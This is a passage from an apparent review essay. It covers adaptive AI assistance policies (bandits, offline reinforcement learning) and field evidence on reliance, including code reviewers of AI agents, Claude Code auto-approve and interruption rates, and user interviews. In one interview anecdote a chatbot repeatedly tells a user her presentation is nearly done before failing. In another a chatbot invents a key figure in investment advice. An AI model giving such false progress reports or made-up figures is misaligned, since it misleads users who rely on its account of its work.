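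They also measure how badly trust is calibrated by subtracting the reward the team earned from the best possible total reward. This measure includes losses that better-calibrated trust could not have prevented. If a person scores 7 out of 10, the measure is 3. But if she and the AI were both wrong on two of the three questions she missed, changing how much she trusted the AI could have gained her only one point.

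## Choosing a policy for a user who is still learning

In the Harvard and trust-triggered experiments, researchers set the rules for who got which help before participants began. A system can instead learn its own assistance policy by trying different forms of help and recording how well people answer with each. Researchers have tried two main methods. A contextual bandit picks the form of help with the best expected immediate result for this user and question. Reinforcement learning can also account for how the help changes the user, so it can accept a worse answer now if that leads to better ones later.

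The difference matters if early assistance changes how carefully people use an AI later, as Swaroop and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest. A new user may get fewer answers right on questions that teach her to check the AI's advice, and a bandit algorithm counts those mistakes but not any later benefit from what she learned.

### Modiste: what helps this user now

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a contextual bandit called Modiste. It starts with no information about the user. For each question *x* and each form of help *A*, it estimates *r*_A(*x*), the chance that this user will answer *x* wrongly with that help. With perfect estimates, the best policy would be to pick the form of help with the lowest chance of error. Modiste has to learn the estimates as it goes:

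1. It sets every estimate to 50%.
2. When a question arrives, it picks the form of help with the lowest value of *r*_A(*x*) + *b*_A(*x*). The second term is for exploration. In methods of this kind, it makes a form of help look better if the system has rarely tried it on similar questions.
3. The user answers, and the system stores the question, the help and whether the answer was wrong.
4. It updates its estimates and goes back to step 2.

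Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of making the estimates. One assumes that the chance of error is a linear function of the question's features. The other, K-nearest neighbours, finds the most similar questions the user has already answered and averages her error rate on them. Suppose it uses five neighbours, and the next question is about biology. The user got one wrong of the five most similar questions she answered with a language model's help, and three wrong of the five she answered alone. The estimates are 20% and 60%, so the system will probably show her the language model's answer.

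The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the image task, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of how several other people had labelled the picture. The researchers corrupted the images so that people could recognise birds without help, but needed the model's prediction for deer and cats, and the other people's labels for horses and frogs. In the other task, 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, alone or with answers from InstructGPT-3.5, an early language model.

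On the images, the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative (p < 0.001), including always giving the same help and following a majority vote among ten earlier learned policies. On the multiple-choice questions, people did better with either version of Modiste than on their own (p < 0.01), but Bhatt and colleagues found no difference between Modiste and always showing the language model's answer.

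The image result is limited evidence for personalising, because the researchers corrupted pictures of the same kinds of animal for everyone, which made the best policy nearly the same for everyone. It shows that a system can learn which help suits which picture, but not that it can adapt to differences between people. The multiple-choice task was a better test of that. Modiste often learned to hide the language model's answers on mathematics, the model's weakest topic, from people who were good at mathematics. This policy makes sense, but it didn't measurably reduce errors.

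The groups were also small, with five people per condition on the images and ten on the questions. Bhatt and colleagues counted errors only on the last ten questions, after the system had done most of its learning. Someone who makes extra mistakes during the first fifty questions because the system is trying out unhelpful forms of assistance may never make up for them.

The size of the differences between forms of help probably explains why Modiste worked on one task and not the other. If a user gets 60% of one kind of picture wrong with one form of help and 10% with another, about five tries with each are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. If the error rates are 35% and 20%, it takes about 70 tries with each. A bandit algorithm will often pick the better form of help much sooner, but participants answered only about 15 questions per topic in total.

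Modiste also treats the user as unchanging. The estimate *r*_A(*x*) depends on the question and the help, not on what the user has learned so far. Yet participants found out after each answer whether they and the help had been right, so that they could learn when to rely on it. Their early answers may therefore be poor predictors of their later ones.

The system could then make the same mistake as a user who gives up on an AI after a bad start. Suppose a new user accepts the language model's wrong answers in mathematics, so the system stops showing her the model's answers in that subject. By question 40, she has learned from the biology questions to check the model's answers, and she could now use its help in mathematics. But the system's records still show that this help hurts her. The exploration term will eventually make the system try again, but one try won't outweigh the old results.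 Giving recent answers more weight would help the system keep up with changes in the user, but the system still wouldn't choose help with the aim of changing how she uses the model.

### Rewards that arrive later

Reinforcement learning models a problem as a series of states. In each state, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the state describes the user and the question, and the action is a form of help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a made-up person. For example, pilates and yoga were a better choice than running and rope skipping for someone who wanted to become more flexible. The paper is a revised version of *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted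 Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* and reports the same experiments.

The state has five parts:

| Part of the state | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) | Low or high |
| What decides the question | Intensity, goal, medical condition or safety |
| The AI's recommendation | Right or wrong |
| The user's record so far on questions decided by the same thing | Low or high |
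| The user's score on three opening questions without help | Low or high |

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each one, the system can give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both. The explanation is a short fact, such as "pilates supports flexibility". When the AI is wrong, the fact is still true but irrelevant.

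To collect data, the researchers had 142 people answer 24 questions each with randomly chosen forms of help, along with nine test questions without any. They then used Q-learning, which keeps a running value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for giving help *a* in state *s*. For each recorded answer, it makes this adjustment:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × (best *Q* in the next state) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

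Here *α* sets the size of the adjustment, *r* is the reward, and the discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward ten questions later counts for about 90% of its value. With *γ* = 0, later rewards count for nothing, and *Q* settles near the average immediate reward.

The reward combines two outcomes:

*r* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* + *λ* × *d*

The first, *p*, is 1 if the user gets the current question right. The second, *d*, is 1 if she later gets a test question of the same type right without help. Because the researchers had the complete record of each session, they could go back and attach the test result to the help that came before it. They made three policies by changing the two settings:

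| Policy | *λ* | *γ* | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | Getting this question right |
| Learning | 1 | 0.99 | Getting later test questions right |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0 | Both, equally |

### Why this isn't planning over strategies

The revised paper argues that reinforcement learning suits this problem better than a bandit because it can capture how help changes people's later behaviour. But the accuracy policy has a discount factor of zero, so it is in effect a contextual bandit trained on stored data. It would give the same help however many questions the user had left.

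The combined policy also has a discount factor of zero, but it can still favour help with a later benefit because its reward already includes the test result. This works only for benefits that the researchers decided in advance to measure. If some form of help taught people to catch the AI's mistakes on later questions, neither policy's reward would include that benefit.

The learning policy does look ahead, but not very far, because each state records the user's progress only on the type of question she is currently answering. Questions in the training data came in random order, and the next one was of the same type only about a quarter of the time. When it was a different type, the next state contained no information about the effect of the last piece of help.

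None of the five parts of the state records whether the user checks the AI's advice, accepts it or ignores it. Her record on a type of question comes closest, but it includes questions she answered with help, so someone who accepts good advice unchecked looks as if she knows the subject. The training data would also have been of little use for planning over such strategies. Nearly everyone saw a mixture of help throughout, so the data can't show how people's behavior after a mixture differs from their behavior after constant advice.

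### What the policies achieved

In Experiment 1, 316 people answered 21 questions with the accuracy policy, the learning policy, or a recommendation and explanation every time. The AI was right on 15 of the 21. In Experiment 2, 964 people answered 15 questions, and the researchers added the combined policy, explanations without recommendations, and random help. In both experiments, people answered test questions without help before and after. Buçinca and colleagues analysed people with low and high need for cognition separately:

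| Comparison | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: accuracy policy or constant recommendations, score with help | Accuracy policy better (p = 0.01) | Accuracy policy better (p = 0.0003) |
| Experiment 1: accuracy or learning policy, score with help | No clear difference | Accuracy policy better |
| Experiment 1: learning or accuracy policy, later score without help | Learning policy better (p = 0.02) | No clear difference |
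| Experiment 1: learning policy or constant recommendations, later score without help | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Experiment 2: accuracy policy or any of the three non-adaptive kinds of help, score with help | Accuracy policy better | Accuracy policy better |
| Experiment 2: learning or accuracy policy, later score without help | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The gains in accuracy are convincing because they appeared in both groups and both experiments. The learning policy had much less effect. It beat only the accuracy policy and did no better than constant recommendations, so the accuracy policy may have taught people less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, and that no one has yet found a form of help that reliably teaches.

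The accuracy policy worked mainly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. It could do this because its state included whether the recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Swaroop and colleagues' policy for overreliers also had this information. The non-adaptive kinds of help did not use it, so the experiments can't show that reinforcement learning added anything to a simple rule of showing the advice when it is right and hiding it when it is wrong.

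Results from Experiment 1 suggest that the simple rule would have done well. People with high need for cognition scored 59% alone and 75% with the accuracy policy, while the AI alone scored 71%. If they had followed every correct recommendation and answered 59% of the remaining questions correctly on their own, they would have scored about 88%. Scoring higher than the AI was therefore a fairly low bar for a system that had data on when the AI was wrong.

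Learning the policy from data revealed a pattern that a designer might have missed. When the AI was wrong, no help was clearly best for people with high need for cognition. For people with low need for cognition, a button that revealed the advice worked about as well as no help. They pressed it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with high need for cognition, so having the button was much like having no help.

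In Experiment 2, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (p = 0.04), but they also did worse when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues call this overreliance, but their measure counts any wrong answer on those questions, and people would have got many of them wrong without the AI. If both effects are real, a system that rewards learning about the task may make people easier to mislead while they are learning.

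Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, has since announced that the study is published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. The school reports the gains in accuracy and presents the method as a way to support people's skills too, but doesn't mention how weak the learning results were. It also describes a system that learns from continuous feedback. In the experiments, however, the researchers fixed the policies beforehand. The system updated its record of each person's answers, but not the rule it used to choose help based on that record.

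### A practice period

An invented example shows what planning over reliance strategies could add. Suppose a user is either a checker, who checks the AI's advice, or an accepter, who follows it unchecked. They get these average scores:

| Assistance policy | Checkers | Accepters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always show advice | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Hide advice when the AI is uncertain | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Hiding uncertain advice protects accepters from many errors, but checkers lose advice they could have used. The system could also start the user with ten practice questions, with a mixture of AI-before, AI-after and no advice, and then show her the advice on all later questions. She scores only 0.80 on each practice question, but she may learn to check.

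An engaged user, who puts effort into the task, has a 40% chance of being a checker without practice and a 90% chance with it. For a disengaged user, practice raises the chance only from 10% to 15%.

For the engaged user, the expected scores per question are:

- hiding uncertain advice, without practice: 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.868
- always showing advice, after practice: 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.908.

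Each practice question lowers her expected number of correct answers by 0.868 − 0.80 = 0.068, so ten lower it by 0.68. After that, she gains 0.04 per question and makes up the loss after 0.68 ÷ 0.04 = 17 further questions. Over 100 questions, including the ten for practice, she gets about 2.9 more right than she would without practice.

For the disengaged user, hiding uncertain advice gives an accuracy of 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.862. Always showing advice gives 0.15 × 0.92 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.818 after practice. She gets fewer answers right both during practice and afterwards, so hiding uncertain advice is always better for her. Over 100 questions, she would get about 4.6 fewer right with practice.

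A rule that scores only the next answer never chooses practice, even for the engaged user. On the first question, it compares 0.80 for practice with 0.868 for hiding uncertain advice and 0.848 for always showing it (0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.80), and picks hiding. The comparison is the same on the second question, so it picks hiding again. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the rule's estimates for the next answer are already correct. A bandit that explores might give her a few practice-like questions by accident, but it would record them as poor results. If she then did better with advice always shown, it would attribute the improvement to the advice, not to the practice.

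The discount factor decides whether a planner chooses differently. If the engaged user will go on using the AI indefinitely, practice gives a weighted average score of

0.80 × (1 − *γ*¹⁰) + 0.908 × *γ*¹⁰.

With *γ* = 0, this is 0.80. With *γ* = 0.95, it is 0.865, still slightly below the 0.868 from hiding uncertain advice. With *γ* = 0.99, it is 0.898, so practice is the better choice. The switch comes at about *γ* = 0.955, so a system that gives too little weight to later results makes the same choice as one that ignores them.

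Developers could also discover that practice raises scores without reinforcement learning, by randomly giving some engaged users the practice period and others none, then comparing their total scores over 100 questions. This treats the whole session as one choice with one reward, so developers wouldn't need to understand how practice changes people's strategies. If total scores have a standard deviation of 8 right answers, about 120 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 2.9.

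### The case against planning ahead

Planning needs much more data than picking the best help for the next question. Buçinca and colleagues collected 3,408 answers given with help, 24 from each of 142 people. Spread over 64 states and four forms of help, that is about 13 answers per combination. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the combinations in which it was wrong had about seven answers each. Adding the user's reliance strategy (checking, accepting or ignoring) to the state would cut that to two or three. The researchers note that there are no guidelines for how many participants such an algorithm needs, and they took their sample size from a calculator for a simpler kind of trial.

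A system can work with less data if its designers assume a model of the user. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, take this approach to tasks with several steps, where an AI suggests moves that the user may reject. They show that suggesting the best move can leave people worse off than no help. For example, a shortcut that needs two unusual turns is bad advice for a driver who will take the first and refuse the second. Their system estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise. This lets it help a new user without any earlier data, but they tested it only in a toy environment.

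Any such model could be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues chose to learn from real people's answers partly because researchers' assumptions about how people use AI have failed before. For example, explanations generally don't help people see when to rely on an AI, though many researchers had assumed they would.

The practice example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If practice raised the engaged user's chance of becoming a checker to 60% instead of 90%, it would take 170 further questions to produce a net benefit, and at 55% it never would. Swaroop and colleagues' evidence for carryover is too uncertain to distinguish between these cases.

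The system also has to identify which users are engaged. Suppose two thirds of the users it labels as engaged really are. Giving practice to everyone with that label would add an average of only 0.4 right answers per person over 100 questions, because losses among the disengaged users would cancel most of the gains. If fewer than 61% of the labeled users were engaged, practice would lower the average. Earlier results give little reason to expect accurate labels, because personality measures predicted overreliance poorly and many people changed groups within a session.

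Measuring people again after practice would limit the losses. If the system found that a disengaged user was still accepting everything and went back to hiding uncertain advice, she would lose about 0.5 right answers over 100 questions because of practice, instead of 4.6. But the second measurement would be noisy too and would need more probe questions.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the help they get. They get better at the task, they get tired, a colleague warns them about a bad answer, or the developer replaces the AI with a better one. If a system compares users before and after practice, all of these effects will look like effects of practice. Random assignment solves this problem while developers are collecting data, but a policy learned from last year's data may be based on habits people no longer have.

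Practice can also harm people other than the user. The ten practice questions in the example lower an engaged user's score by about two thirds of a right answer, which would be hard to justify if the questions were about real patients. Using old cases with known answers would avoid this. Practice would then take only the user's time, and the system could also give her outcome feedback.

### When a fixed policy is enough

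If one form of help is best for nearly everyone, the system has little to gain from learning about each user. Most of Bhatt and colleagues' participants did better with the language model's answers than alone, and always showing those answers worked as well as Modiste. The case for personalising would be even weaker if the model were better than the user at all four topics. In their simulations, the choice of policy also made no difference for people who did equally well with every form of help.

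A fixed policy is also better for people who will use a tool only a few times. In the practice example, even an engaged user needs 27 questions in all before practice has helped as much as it has hurt. Someone who opens a tool five times a year won't reach that number before the tool changes. Both kinds of learning system also lack the results they need to learn from when the correct answers come late or never.

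When the AI can predict its own errors well, hiding uncertain advice from every user is probably the best starting policy. In the example, this policy scores between 0.86 and 0.88 whatever the user's strategy, so the system doesn't need to identify that strategy. The strongest results in this research, from Swaroop and colleagues and from Buçinca and colleagues, also came mostly from withholding wrong advice.

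If the AI can't tell when it is likely to be wrong, that option is unavailable and practice looks much better. The alternative is to always show advice, which without practice gives the engaged user 0.848 per question and the disengaged user 0.812. Users lose less by practicing in this case, because they were making more mistakes anyway. The engaged user makes up the loss after 8 further questions and the disengaged user after 20. Since both benefit, the system could give everyone the same ten practice questions without determining who is engaged.

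## Reliance over months of real use

A practice period is worthwhile only if the habits it teaches last, but most of the relevant experiments took less than an hour. Records of ordinary work cover months, but the people in them were not randomly assigned different kinds of assistance. If reliance on an AI grows over time, people may have learned when it is right. But the AI may also have improved, people may have started giving it easier tasks, or the users who disliked it may have left.

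Average reliance can rise when users who rely on the AI less stop using it, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Suppose 50 users accept 40% of an AI's suggestions and another 50 accept 80%, so the average is 60%. If half of the first group leaves, the average among the remaining users is 67%.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers who want to change a project on GitHub, a code-sharing website, submit a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) had already analysed the same reviews.

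The average reviewer approved 30.5% of the agents' requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

The September paper describes this rise as gradual because a straight line fitted it better than a series of sudden jumps. The average did rise gradually, but it would also have done so if each reviewer had abruptly become more lenient at a different point. Half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is too few to tell whether they changed gradually or abruptly.

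The researchers had also expected the reviewers' comments to get worse. They measured how varied the wording was (in two ways), how often comments pointed to specific code, and whether they asked a question or suggested an action. Across 10,104 comments, none of these measures fell significantly.

However, these measures cover only the comments people wrote. In the June paper, Yu and colleagues found that comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. The average comment stayed about the same length, so reviewers seem to have kept writing the same kind of comment, but less often.

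The June paper takes this as a sign of habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect code less after many good experiences. Its main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut back more on comments (a correlation of −0.56). The paper argues that if reviewers had simply learned that the agents were reliable, they would have approved more code but inspected it as thoroughly as before.

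This argument is weak. Reviewers who approve a change usually have less to say about it than those who ask for corrections, so the two trends would occur together even if reviewers read every line. And by the benchmark for when checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who learns that an agent seldom errs *should* check it less. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a request spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long people spent reading.

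### Better code, easier code or more lenient reviewers?

In January, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' requests and 38% of the human-written ones. By June, approval of the agents' requests had risen by about 10 percentage points. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects didn't rise, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

To test whether better agents explained the rise in approval, the researchers estimated how each reviewer's approval changed with experience and with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers but with the date for only 46%, which is some evidence that better AI wasn't the main cause. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so a couple of dozen reviews can't separate the two effects well. All four main agents also received updates during 2025.

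The evidence on whether tasks became easier is weaker. The median number of changed lines stayed flat, but a change of the same length can be much simpler. Programmers may have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. Reviewers would then rightly approve more of the agent's work without having changed how they review.

Because the analysis compares each reviewer with herself, reviewers leaving can't produce the rise as they did in the invented example. But only 400 of the 2,494 reviewers in the dataset reviewed ten or more requests. Someone who gave up on agents after three bad requests isn't in the analysis, so the results describe people who kept going.

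The most useful missing information is how often the approved code later turned out to be faulty. Without it, approval rates can't show whether overreliance rose.

In their September paper, Yu and colleagues propose another way to spot habituation. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that a reviewer's later comments differed from her earlier ones by more than chance would predict. They interpret this as a change in personal style, but she may just have been reviewing different code. Their best detector of late-stage comments is not yet very useful as a warning, because its F1 score was 0.74 and labelling every comment "late" would have scored 0.71.

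### From approving each step to watching for trouble

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before running a command or editing a file. Users can turn these requests off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

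People can approve more and interrupt more at the same time if they switch from checking each step to watching for trouble. Suppose the agent needs 12 commands to fix a bug, and the ninth is a mistake. A new user sees 12 requests for permission and can refuse the ninth, so she has no need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the commands run, notices that something has gone wrong, and stops the agent.

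Watching an agent takes fewer decisions, but it catches an error only after the agent has made it. This is a good tradeoff when mistakes are rare and easy to undo. Anthropic points out that software is unusually well suited to this because people can test and compare code before they release it. In fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, people may change their habits more slowly or in a different way.

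Experienced users probably interrupt more even within the same mode, perhaps because they attempt harder tasks or have become better at spotting problems. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions. For the change in mode alone to explain this, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when auto-approving, assuming sessions in both modes had similar numbers of turns. That gap is probably too large to be realistic.

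The figures are also averages over many people, so they may combine experienced users who auto-approve everything and look away with others who approve each step and interrupt often. Anthropic doesn't report how often people interrupt in auto-approved sessions, which would help show whether they are watching. Not every interruption is a sign of oversight, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

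However, new users may check less than their manual approvals suggest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. A user who already approves requests without reading them gives up little checking by switching to auto-approve.

### Who gets to 750 sessions

The Claude Code figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least five a day. Most users never work at that pace, so the most experienced users in the data may be quite different from the newest ones. If these heavy users had auto-approved often from their first week, the average rate of auto-approval would rise with experience even if no one had changed their behavior.

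Anthropic attributes the shift to trust that builds steadily, but acknowledges that part of it may come from the default setting. Everyone starts with permission requests turned on, so people who always wanted them off will turn them off once they find out how.

Better AI could also explain some of the trend, since users' later sessions often used newer models. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People would step in less if the agent made fewer mistakes, whether or not they had learned anything.

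Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-standing users of the chatbot Claude.ai attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often, so easier tasks look like a less likely explanation for their success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference in success at roughly 4 percentage points after allowing for the task, model, type of use and country. However, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, the data came from a single week in February. People who get good results are more likely to stay, so data from one week can't show how much anyone improved with practice.

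### Six months in one institute

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. Each time, they asked people how they used AI and whether they could check its answers, then gave them the same four mathematical problems.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
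| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Say they can solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Correct answers to the test problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the hard part of working with AI has moved from producing answers to verifying them, but this goes well beyond their evidence. The drop from 86% to 68% amounts to about four people and could easily be chance. Some people also left between surveys and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The rise in daily use is too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect these changes in who answered, and the researchers don't report how individuals changed.

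Even if confidence in checking really fell, the reason isn't clear. People may have got out of practice, as some of the experiments on losing access to AI suggest. Or they may have learned, from seeing enough convincing mistakes, that checking is harder than they had thought. Accuracy on the test problems barely changed, which gives little support for a large loss of skill, although only 15 people answered the hardest problem in the second survey.

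Saying you can check an answer is also different from checking it. On the hardest problem in the third survey, 94% of those who gave an opinion thought their solution was correct, but only 48% of the answers were. The gap may not reflect overconfidence alone, because the confidence question was meant for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered. Hümmer and colleagues suggest giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions to see whether they find the errors, which would be a much better test of checking.

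How often people use AI is an even poorer guide to how they rely on it, especially at work. *When Less Is More* (2026) examined the text and timing of every query at an employer that set a target for AI use. Lowering the target reduced total use but improved the mix of queries and increased sales. Employees had apparently made some of the earlier queries to meet the target.

### People who keep using AI despite its errors

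Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, found little sign that a serious failure drives users away, although the experiments on early errors suggest it would drive away some. They studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The main participants, all daily chatbot users, recorded video diaries in 2025 and then gave interviews of about two hours.

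One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in much more important parts of her life. A medical student wasn't put off either when he found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

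Beacock and colleagues argue that people decide whether to keep using AI mainly by how much more capable it makes them feel, and that models based on trust in the machine's reliability leave this out. This is a helpful correction to the laboratory work, because in most of those experiments the AI did only one task, so participants had little besides its errors to judge it by. Someone who uses a chatbot for help with emails, health questions and their career can still find it well worth having after it fails badly at one of them.

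But people can decide to keep using an AI without deciding to accept its answers unchecked. One participant, a salesman, said he would take the risk when an error was unlikely and wouldn't do him much harm. Someone who reasons like that might still check anything important.

The sample also makes the main finding less surprising. If 30 of 100 new users quit after a bad failure, a researcher who recruits only daily users will meet none of them, and those who remain will all report that errors didn't make them quit. The study therefore shows that some people tolerate serious errors, but not how common this is among everyone who tries a chatbot. Interviews also can't establish whether people's gains came from learning to use the AI, from better AI, or from choosing tasks that suited it. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the research.

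### From the first weeks to later habits

Many participants in Beacock and colleagues' study had been very impressed early on, and this seemed to make them more forgiving of later failures. But they were already daily users when the researchers met them, so the evidence about those early weeks comes from memory. Most people in Hümmer and colleagues' first survey were also already using ChatGPT.

Only one of the field sources was designed to connect people's earlier and later relationships with AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows participants in a five-week experiment from 2024 to test whether their motives for using AI predict problematic use a year later. It doesn't measure whether they check the AI's answers, and the five weeks of assigned use weren't necessarily their first weeks with AI.

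The code-review data could support a more direct test, because they include each person's first recorded reviews of agents' code. Researchers could compare reviewers whose first few requests were bad with those whose first few were good, and check which group was stricter 20 reviews later. They would have to compare reviewers within the same project, because an agent that struggles with a project's code will produce bad work both early and late. Neither paper makes this comparison.

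Anthropic is in an even better position because its figures start with the first session on each new account, and it can link an account's sessions over time. But it has published only averages by number of sessions. A new account may also belong to someone who has already used other coding agents for a year.

Claude Code's default acts as an assistance policy, since it makes nearly everyone start by approving each step. If the first policy fixed people's strategies permanently, far fewer of them should later switch to auto-approve than do, although the heavy users at 750 sessions may never have been typical. People who start by approving each step may still supervise the agent better after they stop doing so. Anthropic could test this by randomly giving some new users a different default, such as permission requests only for actions that are hard to undo. After a month, it would give everyone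 the same settings and record how often they caught the agent's mistakes, including people who had stopped using Claude Code in the count.
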